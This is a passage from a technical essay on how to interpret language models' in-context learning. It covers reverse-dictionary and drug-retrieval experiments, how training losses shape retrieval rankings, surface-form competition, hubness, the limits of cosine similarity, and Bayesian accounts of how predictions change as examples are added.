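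The words came from THINGS, a database of 1,854 concrete objects. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the expected word or a listed synonym. A follow-up in PNAS, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested LLaMA3-70B, an open model from Meta. The model's accuracy rose from 79.51 percent with one example to 89.45 percent with 24, which nearly halved the error rate. Further examples added little.

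Each of SynerGPT's tuples can add evidence about the unknown drug, whereas the reverse-dictionary examples are about other objects, so only the description gives the model information specific to the query. The ten-point rise therefore reflects better use of the same description. For instance, the model may learn from the examples to answer with a short name and how specific that name should be.

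The 2024 experiments support this for some models. Xu and colleagues compared prompts with 24 correct examples, prompts with 24 examples that each paired a description with the wrong word, and prompts with no examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Plain question | 24 correct examples | 24 mismatched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 30.6 | 60.1 | 47.0 |
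| Falcon-RW-7B | 45.6 | 67.8 | 54.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0 | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 57.2 | 78.3 | 0.1 |

Even mismatched examples helped Pythia and Falcon-RW, presumably because they still showed the form of the answer. With the same kind of examples, Mistral and LLaMA2 gave almost no correct answers. LLaMA2 clearly still knew the words, since it answered 57.2 percent of the plain questions correctly. The mismatched examples lowered its score to 0.1 percent by changing which answers it gave, though that score alone would suggest that it didn't know the words.

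The models might also have memorised dictionary definitions, so that a correct answer would require little inference. Xu and colleagues tested this indirectly in the later paper by having GPT-3.5 write new descriptions of the same objects. LLaMA3-70B still named 83.00 percent of them, so memorised wording cannot account for most of its success. When the researchers shuffled all the words in the original descriptions, the model scored 77.52 percent. The right collection of words therefore seems to be enough for most objects, though the model gains a little from grammar.

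The PNAS paper also examined the second-to-last layer's hidden state at the final arrow. For a given set of examples, Xu and colleagues measured how similar these hidden states were for every pair of objects. They repeated this with 120 examples and calculated the rank correlation between the two lists of similarities. The correlation rose from 0.800 with one example to 0.970 with 24.

These figures measure whether the same objects stay relatively close together across contexts, for instance whether the hidden state for "dog" is closer to that for "wolf" than to that for "moon" in both. They do not directly compare a word's hidden state in one context with its hidden state in another. The value was already 0.800 after one example, so most of this structure was present almost from the start.

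Across different numbers of examples, this measure had a correlation of 0.976 with accuracy. That is weaker evidence of a connection than it sounds, because any two curves that rise and then level off together will be highly correlated. Xu and colleagues caution that language models do not necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

### One false label

The most informative part of the PNAS paper is a control with a misleading example. Xu and colleagues gave the model a description with a false label, along with correct examples about other objects, and then repeated the description as the query. The false label was a capital letter, a random string of letters or the name of another object. With "Earth's natural satellite ⇒ K" in the input, a model would answer "K" if it copied the label and "moon" if it worked from the meaning of the description.

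When the false pair was the only example, LLaMA3-70B repeated the label. With more correct examples of other objects, it gradually shifted to the right word, whatever the type of label. The smaller LLaMA3-8B also shifted, but it never regained its normal accuracy and did particularly badly with letters and random strings.

This control separates copying from inference better than ordinary accuracy does. The ordinary test cannot measure how strongly the model tends to copy, because the context does not contain the answer. If the context contained the true pair, copying and inference would both produce "moon". With a false label, they produce different answers. Xu and colleagues counted each separately, so a drop in copying does not automatically count as success.

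Copying the label can be reasonable, though. If someone's only example calls Earth's satellite K, answering K follows their usage. After twenty examples with ordinary names, answering K is less reasonable because the K looks like an error. We would expect this shift from a model that infers the task from all the examples together.

Xu and colleagues present the control as a test of whether the model works like a lookup table, but it tests only lookup in the context. The model could still produce "moon" because it learned to associate that description with the word during training. The added examples might also weaken copying by making the input longer. Replacing them with the same amount of unrelated text would show how much the correct examples matter.

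Another result suggests that more than recognizing errors is involved. When the label was the right word, accuracy fell slightly as examples were added, eventually dropping below that in the ordinary test, where the answer is absent. Xu and colleagues attribute this to subtle conflicts between examples. The model may also have learned that each answer appears only once in the list, and so avoided repeating any. This would also make it copy fewer false labels, even if it had not detected that they were false.

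Repetition can also be mistaken for inference in tests with invented words. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) tested 45 small language models for mutual exclusivity, the tendency of children to assume that a new word names the object they have no name for. On average, the models made the expected choice on 6.0 of 8 items when the context contained only the invented word, but on only 2.7 when they had the full context, which included the information needed to work out the answer. The paper attributes the high score to priming, because mentioning an invented word made such words more likely in general, while mentioning a familiar noun made them less likely.

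*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) guards against a similar shortcut by using two invented words in each item and swapping their roles across items, so a model cannot succeed by choosing the only new word or by always choosing the same one of the two.

Repeating a label from the context is sometimes the right answer. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) shows vision-language models a picture of a new object with an invented name, along with four captioned distractor pictures, then has them name an altered version of the object. The models can't have learned the name in training, so they have to take it from the context. The paper tests how far the object can change before they stop using the name.

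### Producing a word and choosing from a list

Unlike in candidate retrieval, the model in the reverse dictionary task can produce any text. Xu and colleagues have it generate an answer by repeatedly taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). Because there are no ranks to compare, answering "pancake" to a description of a crêpe scores zero, the same as answering "bicycle".

A researcher could use the same model for retrieval by calculating the probability of every word on a fixed list, but the top word might not be the one the model generates. Suppose that, after a description of a spiny animal, the model gives "hedgehog" a probability of 0.3 as a single token and "sea" a probability of 0.4. If "urchin" follows "sea" with a probability of 0.6, "sea urchin" has a probability of 0.24. The model would generate "sea urchin" because "sea" is the most probable first token,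 but "hedgehog" would rank higher on the list.

Exact matching of generated answers ignores near misses, and its results depend on which synonyms count as correct. Ranking a fixed list of words reveals near misses, but it can make a model look better than it is if the list omits wrong answers that the model would have ranked above the right one.

The shortest possible list has two candidates. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) uses such pairs to separate memory for trained nouns from generalisation to new ones. A model passes a test item if it gives the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one. For new nouns, both continuations name shapes, so a model that has learned only that a shape should come next can't use that to choose between them. Guessing would still be right half the time, whereas a model that had to generate the shape would be unlikely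 to get it right by chance.

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) uses both kinds of test. Its training method, Minnow, replaces each new word with a placeholder, much as SynerGPT does for drugs, and trains the model to generate more uses of the word from a few examples. Fine-tuning existing language models with Minnow made them better at telling new words apart, where they choose between given options, and at writing new sentences and definitions for those words. A written definition can reveal a partly correct inference that no single word on a list would capture, but someone has to judge whether it is right.

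## What the nearest candidate stands for

The candidate nearest to a prediction is not always the most probable one. When the examples leave several drugs possible, a model like SynerGPT still outputs a single vector, and its training loss determines which vector is best. First place in the ranked list therefore means different things for models with different losses. Which candidate ranks first also depends on the pool and the similarity measure.

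The derivations below assume an ideal model, which makes the best possible predictions under its loss. They also use the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the evidence in the context. Real models fall short of this ideal, but training pushes them toward it.

### Squared and cosine loss give an average

Let candidate i have the embedding vᵢ and the posterior πᵢ, and let m be the average of the embeddings weighted by the posterior, m = Σᵢ πᵢ vᵢ. Under squared loss, the expected error of a prediction p is

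Σᵢ πᵢ ‖vᵢ − p‖² = Σᵢ πᵢ ‖vᵢ − m‖² + ‖m − p‖²

The cross terms vanish because the differences vᵢ − m, weighted by the posterior, sum to zero. Only the last term depends on p, and it is smallest when p = m, so the ideal prediction is the average. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) gives the same proof in more general notation. According to a result cited in *A Cramér-Rao Type Bound for Bayesian Risk with Bregman Loss* (2020), the average is also optimal for a wider family of losses, the Bregman divergences, and for no others.

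If every vector has length 1, the expected value of the cosine loss 1 − cos(v, p) is 1 − m · p, which is smallest when p points in the same direction as m. If the embeddings differ in length, the best p under cosine loss points in the direction of their average after each is scaled to length 1, whereas squared loss gives the longer ones more weight.

Ranking the pool against m gives candidate j the score

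cos(m, vⱼ) = Σᵢ πᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ) / ‖m‖

for vectors of length 1. Since ‖m‖ is the same for every candidate, the ranking depends on each candidate's average similarity to all the possible answers. A candidate can score well because it resembles several probable answers, even if it is improbable itself.

Suppose the pool contains three unit vectors in a plane: A at 0 degrees, C at 60 degrees and B at 120 degrees. The posterior is 0.45 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.45 for B. The posterior-weighted average is (0.275, 0.476), which points at 60 degrees. Retrieval therefore returns C, the least likely candidate, with a cosine of 1, while A and B each have a cosine of 0.5. C would come first even if the evidence had ruled it out, because the average of A and B alone also points at 60 degrees.

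Now suppose one more example rules out B. The posterior becomes 0.82 for A and 0.18 for C, the average turns to about 10 degrees, and A comes first with a cosine of 0.99. The new example contained no information about whether A or C was right, since A was 4.5 times as likely as C both before and after it. But someone reading the two lists might conclude that the model inferred C and then changed to A.

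The length of the average reflects the uncertainty. It rises from 0.55 to 0.92 with the new example, and it can approach 1 only if nearly all the probability lies on candidates that point in almost the same direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the ranked list omits this information. A researcher could report the length separately for a model trained with squared loss, but cosine loss does not train the length of the prediction.

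### Contrastive loss gives a ratio

SynerGPT's main retrieval model uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for picking out the right molecule from a batch. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) derived the ideal score for this type of loss.

Suppose a batch contains one right answer, drawn from the posterior p(x|c) for the context c, and other items drawn from the base rate p(x). When the other items are the right answers to other training questions, the base rate is how often each item is a right answer in training. The probability that item i is the right answer and the rest are not is proportional to p(xᵢ|c) times the base rates of all the other items. Dividing by the product of all the base rates gives

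P(i is right) = [p(xᵢ|c) / p(xᵢ)] / Σⱼ [p(xⱼ|c) / p(xⱼ)]

The loss is lowest when the share the model assigns to each item equals this probability. The ideal score therefore ranks items by their posterior divided by their base rate, whatever the batch size.

In the three-candidate example, let the base rates be 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C:

| Candidate | Posterior | Base rate | Cosine with the average | Posterior / base rate |
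|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

B now comes first and A last, although they are equally likely, because the ratio measures how much the context has changed each candidate's probability. The context raised B from 0.3 to 0.45 and lowered A from 0.6 to 0.45. If the next example rules out B, the ratios become 1.36 for A and 1.82 for C, so the top candidate changes from B to C. With the averaged prediction, the same evidence changed the top candidate from C to A.

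The two kinds of model also differ when there are no examples yet. The posterior then equals the base rate, so every ratio is 1 and the ideal contrastive score favours no candidate. The average of the three vectors, weighted by base rate, points at about 35 degrees. C therefore ranks first again, with a cosine of 0.90, even though its base rate is only 0.1.

A researcher who knows the base rates can recover the posterior by multiplying each ratio by its base rate and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This does not work for SynerGPT's held-out drugs because they were never right answers in training, which makes their base rate zero and the ratio undefined. Their scores depend on how the network extrapolates from other drugs.

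The wrong items in a batch also affect what the model learns. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a speech model whose features identified speech sounds with 57.3 percent accuracy when the wrong items came from a mixture of speakers and 64.6 percent when they came from the same speaker. In both cases, none came from the current recording. The difference is probably because the speaker's voice helps to pick out the right item only when the wrong ones come from other people. By the same logic, a drug model whose batches mix very different molecules may learn to retrieve the right chemical family without learning to distinguish its members.

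Scores from different contexts can be hard to compare. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) notes that this kind of loss determines the ratio only up to a multiplicative constant, and the proof in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) allows this constant to depend on the context. The constant does not affect the order within one list, but if the top score rises when the context grows from two examples to twelve, the top candidate has not necessarily become more probable.

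### One vector for several answers

The ratio is the ideal if the model can give each candidate any score. A model that outputs one vector cannot do this, because each score is the dot product of that vector and the candidate's vector. SynerGPT, for example, outputs 512 numbers, which cannot produce every possible pattern of scores over 2,956 drugs.

The part of the loss that compares one prediction with many molecules shows what happens instead. For a prediction p of length 1, its expected value is approximately

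−e^τ (m · p) + log Σⱼ exp(e^τ vⱼ · p)

where the sum runs over the batch. The first term pulls the prediction toward the posterior average, just as cosine loss does. The second term pushes it away from vectors that are common in the batches. If e^τ is small, the best direction is close to m − b, where b is the average of the embeddings weighted by their base rates. In the example, m − b points at 150 degrees, which puts B first, C second and A last, the same order as the ratios.

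This correction does not always prevent the problem with averages. In a large pool whose vectors point in all directions, b is close to zero, so m − b is close to m and the prediction can still point at an unlikely candidate between two likely ones.

In *Beyond Single Embeddings*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a single vector can represent several answers. They gave each input five right answers, using five fixed transformations that placed the answers far apart. Each training step used one of the five, picked at random, as the target. The single-vector model, trained with a contrastive loss, ranked all five in its top ten in at most about 20 percent of cases. A model that output several vectors in turn did so in every case.

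When the transformations were linear, the single-vector model failed every time. Chen and colleagues think this is because two pairs of the transformations were exact opposites. The pull toward the average would explain the failure, since a vector and its negative average to zero.

The gains were much smaller on two datasets of real text (4 and 21 percent), where the right documents for a question tended to resemble each other. Averaging is therefore likely to mislead most when the remaining candidates differ widely. In candidate retrieval, this probably happens most often after only a few examples, when a researcher wants to see how the inference begins. A model with several output vectors could return both A and B in the example above, instead of the unlikely C.

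### Output probability and different wordings

A language model outputs probabilities directly. Its training loss is lowest when the probability it gives each continuation equals that continuation's posterior probability, so ranking a list by output probability would tie A and B and put C last. This ranking is the easiest to interpret, but the model assigns probabilities to strings of text, so an answer's probability may be split among several wordings.

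Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, illustrated the problem by asking GPT-3 for the most populous country in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but ranked "Canada" above "U.S. of A." Different wordings of the same answer share its probability, so a rare wording of the right answer can rank below a wrong answer.

Their remedy divides the probability of each string after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". This is again the posterior divided by the base rate. Suppose "U.S. of A." gets 1 percent of the total probability of all wordings for the United States, with or without the question. That 1 percent appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the rare wording gets the same score as the common one.

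Dividing by the base rate can also remove useful information. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on one set of science questions, OpenBookQA, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent, but lowered it on another, ARC Easy, from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that right answers in ARC Easy tend to be phrases that are likely even without the question.

They used COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, to argue that competition between wordings was the main reason plain probability did worse. Normally, the model gets "The bar closed because" and scores two continuations, "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, it gets each cause in turn and scores the same continuation, "the bar closed", so different wordings no longer compete. Plain probability should then do better, but it improved for only four of the eight models, and the average gain was 0.7 points. The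 largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent, while division had raised it to 89.2 percent on the original questions. Division therefore seems to help for some other reason as well.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) worked out when competition could change the result. The top answer cannot change if the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, the remaining 0.10 cannot reverse their order, even if all of it belongs to other words for a puddle. When models trained to follow instructions were given two solved examples and the options in the prompt, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of their answers on three datasets.

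Other models are still sensitive to wording. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained English models on a set of documents and Spanish models on a translation of them. On ARC Easy, the smallest English model scored 71.6 percent and its Spanish counterpart 66.3 percent when they ranked the given options, but 33.1 and 33.2 percent when they had to write the answer. Scoring each option by the most probable of up to six wordings reduced the gaps between models with the same knowledge by 14 to 96 percent.

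The wrong options also had extra wordings. This matters because the best of six scores is nearly always higher than a single score. When only the right answers were scored by their best paraphrase, the small English model's accuracy rose by about 8 points, and some of that rise would occur even if the model had no information about the subject.

The probability of the most likely wording also only approximates the posterior of the answer, which is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Calculating that sum requires deciding which wordings mean the same thing. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases carry different information and that there is no theoretical reason to expect them to be equally probable. For example, "whirlpool bath" describes fewer objects than "bathtub", so part of the difference in their probabilities is justified.

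### What the pool can return

Retrieval from a closed pool always returns a nearest candidate, even when the right answer is not in the pool. If the researcher in the Turkey example had left out Ankara, Rabat would have ranked first after three examples, with a cosine of 0.92, and nothing in the list would have shown that the right answer was missing. The model's prediction is the same with or without Ankara in the pool, so Rabat's first place would not show that the model confuses Turkey with Morocco.

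A narrow pool can also make the results look more coherent than they are. If the pool contains only cancer drugs, every wrong answer will be a cancer drug, even when the prediction is random.

Near-duplicates cause a different problem, because they split a candidate's probability. Suppose A appears in the pool twice, under two names with the same vector. A language model that treats the names as equally likely gives each a probability of 0.225, so B alone ranks first. An averaged prediction doesn't change, because the two entries have the same vector. The ideal contrastive score doesn't change either, because the posterior and the base rate are both halved.

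But the duplicates still tie in the ranking. With ten copies of the right molecule in the pool, a perfect prediction would give the copy marked correct an average rank of 5.5. In SynerGPT, two near-copies of nelarabine ranked above nelarabine itself, which may be a mild case of this problem. Researchers can reduce it by grouping near-duplicates before ranking and reporting the group's rank.

*The Crowded Embedding Space* (2026) derives a formula for how crowding affects document search. A document is the nearest one to its query with a probability of about exp(−MρV), where ρ is the density of documents around it and V is the volume of the region searched. If MρV is the number of rivals expected in that region, the probability is 61 percent with an average of half a rival and 14 percent with two. Two drugs that the model predicts equally well can therefore have very different ranks because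 one has more neighbours.

### Candidates that are near everything

Some items, called hubs, are near neighbours of a large share of all queries. Researchers usually measure this hubness by an item's k-occurrence, which *NeighborRetr* (2025) defines as the number of other items that have it among their k nearest neighbours.

*GICDM* (2026) measured hubness for several image sets and embedding models. In the least affected case, the most frequent 1 percent of images appeared among other images' five nearest neighbours more than four times as often as the average image, and 10 percent of images never appeared. Without hubness, the top 1 percent would appear slightly more than twice as often as average, and less than 1 percent of images would never appear.

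Hubs tend to be items near the centre of the data. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) explains that neural networks often place embeddings in a narrow region, where central items are closer to everything else. Hubness also grows with the number of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) warns that hubs can appear in the results of many unrelated queries.

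Central items are a particular problem for averaged predictions. When the context contains little evidence, the posterior is spread over many candidates and its average lies near the centre of the pool, so a hub is likely to come first. With more evidence, the prediction moves toward the right answer and the hub drops down the list. The first few retrieved molecules may therefore be much the same for every drug, and so uninformative about any particular one. Edwards and colleagues do not report how often each molecule came first, so it is hard to tell whether this affected their examples.

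Two common remedies are centering, which subtracts the average embedding from every vector, and scaling, which lowers the scores of items that are close to many queries. The 2025 paper on dual bank normalisation reports that scaling works better for searches across different kinds of data, such as finding images from text.

A candidate can often rank first without being an error. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) reports that the hubs among language models' predictions are frequent tokens. A word like "the" should often rank first because it is often the right continuation. A drug that ranks first for 5 percent of contexts is suspicious only if it is the right answer much less often.

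### What the cosine measures

Even without hubs, two vectors can have a high cosine for reasons irrelevant to the question. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Each doubling of a word's frequency lowered the cosine by about 0.01, so a 1,000-fold increase would lower it by about 0.1. Using the same form of the word in both cases raised the cosine by 0.056.

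The arbitrary scaling in the earlier film example can have extreme effects. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* describes a linear recommender where one valid choice of scaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. The paper suggests training with cosine similarity from the start. SynerGPT's prediction head is trained this way, but its targets are fixed MegaMolBART vectors. Training can move a prediction closer to a drug's vector, but it cannot adjust the angles between drug vectors to match chemical or medical similarity.

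Researchers can sometimes identify which features produce a high cosine. When two vectors have length 1, their cosine is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates, so each product is that coordinate's contribution. In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) transform the embeddings to make single coordinates easier to interpret, then read each product as the meaning shared along that coordinate.

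In the Turkey example, Ankara's cosine of 0.97 is the sum of 0.74 from the first coordinate and 0.23 from the second, while Istanbul's 0.86 is the sum of 0.55 and 0.31. Ankara leads because of the first coordinate. If other capitals also have high values on that coordinate, this supports the reading that the prediction has moved toward capitals. Someone still has to decide what the coordinate represents, usually by looking at the items that score highest on it.

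### Controls for the pool and the similarity measure

The simplest control is the chance rank, but this assumes that every candidate is equally likely to rank well, and a hub ranks well for almost any prediction. A fairer baseline is the target's average rank for predictions about other drugs. If adavosertib usually ranks third for other drugs, ranking first for its own prediction is weak evidence. Holtzman and colleagues used a similar baseline for language models, ranking the answers without the question. With one of the smaller GPT-3 models, this baseline scored 62.2 percent on a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 58.5 percent when the model was given the question.

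Decoys are wrong candidates that a researcher adds to the pool, and they are informative only if they could plausibly be retrieved. Chen and colleagues added 95,000 random vectors to the 105,000 real targets in their artificial test. In 1,024 dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a random one has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so even the closest of the 95,000 would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with the fixed vector. Decoys like these enlarge the pool and make a given rank look more impressive, but they hardly make the task harder. For drugs, better decoys would be molecules that resemble the target in size and structure but are known to have different effects in combination.

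A "none of these" threshold lets the method return nothing. To set one, a researcher can remove the right answer from the pool in many test cases and record the highest remaining score each time. If 5 percent of these scores exceed the threshold, the method will return a wrong answer in about 5 percent of similar cases where the right answer is missing. Contrastive scores may need a separate threshold for each number of examples, because their constant can change with the context. With a language model, the probability outside the list serves a similar purpose. If the listed answers have a total probability of 0.1, the model would probably generate something else.

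A second embedding can test whether the retrieved items resemble the target in more than one space. The researcher can compare the molecules already retrieved with the target using a separate measure of chemical structure, without retraining the model. For adavosertib, this comparison would replace the reader's judgement of four drawings with four numbers. The five vectors per drug that Edwards and colleagues tried in one variant are not a substitute, because all five come from MegaMolBART and could share its biases.

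It also helps to report all the scores instead of just the order. If the top candidate has a cosine of 0.91 and the next 50 score between 0.90 and 0.91, a slightly different training run could easily put another candidate first. If the next-highest score is 0.60, the top candidate's position is much more stable.

But even the full set of cosines is not enough to identify every averaged prediction. In the three-candidate example, when the model is undecided between A and B, its prediction has a cosine of 1 with C and 0.5 with each of A and B. The cosines would be the same if the model were certain of C. Only the prediction's length would differ (0.55 when undecided, 1 when certain), and length is unreliable in a model trained with cosine loss.

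## How the retrieved candidate changes with each added example

The top candidate can change suddenly even when the candidates' probabilities change gradually. Someone who looks only at the top candidate may therefore attribute an inference to one example when it took several. Researchers often use Bayesian updating, the rule in probability theory for revising beliefs given new evidence, to judge how much an example should change a prediction. Language models roughly follow this rule in some experiments but not in others.

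### Odds that double with each example

For two candidates A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | examples) / P(B | examples) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(examples | A) / P(examples | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before any examples. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the examples are if A is right with how probable they are if B is right. When the examples are independent given the right candidate, the likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for each example.

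Suppose a coin is either fair or follows a fixed pattern of alternating heads and tails, and the odds that it follows the pattern start at 1 to 10. A coin that follows the pattern always produces the next flip in it, while a fair coin does so half the time. Each flip that fits the pattern therefore doubles the odds that the coin is following it.

| Flips seen | Odds of the pattern | Probability of the pattern | Top candidate | Probability that the next flip fits |
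|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 | Fair coin | 0.55 |
| 1 | 2 to 10 | 0.17 | Fair coin | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 to 10 | 0.29 | Fair coin | 0.64 |
| 3 | 8 to 10 | 0.44 | Fair coin | 0.72 |
| 4 | 16 to 10 | 0.62 | Pattern | 0.81 |

The top candidate changes at the fourth flip, but that flip is no stronger evidence than the other three. The odds had already risen eightfold by then, so a flat start to a growth curve is weak evidence that a model is ignoring its examples.

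If the model outputs probabilities, it helps to plot the logarithm of the odds. Each flip carries equal evidence and adds the same amount (ln 2, about 0.69), so the plot is a straight line. The probability itself rises in an S-shaped curve, slowest near 0 and 1.

The point where the top candidate changes also depends on the training loss. If the base rates equal the prior, the ideal contrastive score (posterior divided by base rate) after one flip is 0.167/0.091 = 1.83 for the pattern and 0.92 for the fair coin, so the pattern already ranks first. A model that predicts an average vector might rank a third candidate first for a while, as in the earlier three-candidate example.

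### Selecting a concept

Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning works by this kind of updating. In their theory, each training document comes from a latent concept, a hidden setting that governs the whole text, such as "short biography". To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. When a prompt contains several solved examples, the model infers the concept they share in the same way.

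The mathematics resembles the coin example. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one has changed by a factor of

exp(n · r)

where r is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative value, every wrong concept fades exponentially. With the coin, r is −0.69 for the wrong hypothesis. After ten flips its weight has fallen by a factor of 1,024, and the probability of the pattern is 0.99.

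Prompts complicate this because they don't look like training documents. A biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation, but a prompt may jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model still reaches the best possible predictions if the information within each example outweighs the noise from these unnatural jumps. Longer examples also help because they contain more information.

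They tested the theory on small models trained on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when the training text came from only one concept. The models also failed on prompts based on new concepts. The theory therefore explains how a model might find a candidate it knows from training, but not how SynerGPT could place a held-out drug.

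Accuracy depended on the type of model as well as on the number of examples. With 64 examples, a 12-layer transformer reached 81.2 percent accuracy and an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, reached 95.8 percent, although the LSTM was slightly worse at predicting ordinary text from the same source.

### Sudden shifts on coin flips

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models lists of heads and tails. One task was to classify a sequence as the output of a random process or a non-random algorithm. The sequences repeated a short pattern, and the researchers lengthened them step by step. At first the model assigned a high probability to the sequence being random, but past a certain length it quickly switched to assigning a high probability to a non-random algorithm.

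In another task, the model continued the sequence itself. For the repeating pattern heads, tails, tails, only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations fit, so random guessing would succeed 4.7 percent of the time. With enough repetitions, one version of GPT-3.5 switched abruptly from random-looking flips to almost always continuing the pattern. Another version changed more gradually and never continued the pattern as consistently.

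The researchers interpret the sharp changes as model selection, in which the model predicts using only the most probable hypothesis. Model averaging would instead weight every hypothesis by its probability, which gives the last column of the table above. Selection would predict a fit with probability 0.5 after zero to three flips and 1 after four.

Because the real curves are steep but not vertical, Bigelow and colleagues also describe a compromise that raises each posterior to a power τ and rescales them to sum to 1. In the coin example with τ = 4, the weight on the pattern rises from 0.29 after three flips to 0.87 after four, compared with a rise from 0.44 to 0.62 under averaging.

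A steep curve is not enough to establish selection, though. If one example multiplied the odds by 100, ordinary averaging would take the probability from 0.09 to 0.91 in a single step. In the judgement task, a model trained to give the best answer should also switch from "random" to "non-random" as soon as "non-random" becomes more probable, even if its underlying estimate changes smoothly.

Bigelow and colleagues suspect that many learning curves look smooth because researchers average over many cases, which hides sudden jumps. Suppose 20 drugs each jump from rank 1,000 to rank 1, one drug with each added example. The mean rank would fall steadily by about 50 places per example, although no drug improved gradually. The fall in SynerGPT's mean rank could have come from jumps like these.

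### A formula for the growth curve

The lead author of the coin-flip experiments later worked on a formula for averaged curves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined examples with steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states to push its output in some direction. For a behaviour that the examples demonstrate, they model the log odds as

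log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log odds, m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of examples, and a and γ weight the steering and the examples, respectively. The discount α in the exponent makes each further example count for less. Converting the log odds to a probability gives an S-shaped curve in N^(1−α).

The coin example is the case where α = 0, γ = 0.69 and b = −2.30. The two hypotheses are level when

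N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

which is 3.3 here, so the top candidate changes at the fourth flip. If α were 0.5, N* would be 11.0 and the change would come at the twelfth. Steering that quadrupled the starting odds would bring it forward to the second flip in both cases. A fixed amount of steering can therefore replace very different numbers of examples, depending on the discount.

In the experiments, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B was given up to 128 examples with answers that fitted a persona, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist, and then answered yes or no to whether it would make various statements. The researchers tested 25 different example counts and 33 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random sets of examples for each combination. As predicted, steering toward the persona shifted the curve left, so the model needed fewer examples to adopt it, and steering away shifted the curve right.

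The formula's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities, averaged over five personas. For the crossover points N*, the correlation was 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models and for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed far fewer examples.

These figures make the formula look better tested than it is. The researchers held out steering strengths but not numbers of examples, and many of the strengths were only 0.1 apart. The formula could often do well by interpolating between nearby strengths, without predicting the rest of a growth curve from its beginning. A harder test would be to predict the ranks after 20 examples using only the ranks from the first five.

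The formula also has limits that matter for retrieval. It describes averages, so it doesn't show whether individual curves jump. It compares one behaviour with its opposite, whereas SynerGPT's pool has thousands of candidates. It no longer holds under very strong steering, where answers drift toward 50 percent however many examples the model has.

### When the first examples make predictions worse

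Accuracy sometimes falls with the first few examples before rising as more are added. This happened with GPT-3 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and Xie and colleagues found the same pattern with one of their artificial datasets. They suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar format makes prediction harder at first.

*Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) offers another explanation for this "early ascent" of the error. It studies an ideal model that predicts y from x after training on many straight-line rules, which come in groups. As the model gets examples, it changes the probability it assigns to each group and adjusts its estimate of the rule within each group. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions, the first effect dominates when there are few examples. If those examples make the wrong group more probable, the error rises until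 the second effect corrects it.

Suppose tasks come from two equally likely groups, one with slopes and inputs near +1 and the other with slopes and inputs near −1. A new task has slope +1 but inputs near −1, so its inputs resemble those of the wrong group. Before any examples, the best guess for the slope is about 0, and the squared error at an input of −1 is about 1. If the labels are noisy, the first few examples may move the guess toward −1 and the error toward 4. More examples then move the guess toward +1 and the error toward 0.

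Even with perfect Bayesian updating, a model's error on an unusual task can increase as it gets more examples, although its average error over all the tasks it was trained for can't.

Retrieval could help distinguish the two explanations, since an error curve shows only that predictions got worse. If the early examples evoke a wrong but familiar task, the retrieved candidates should be consistent answers to that task. For instance, a model that has to name capitals might keep returning each country's largest city. If the format merely distracts the model, the wrong answers should be more scattered. Neither paper reports this comparison.

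### Do language models really update this way?

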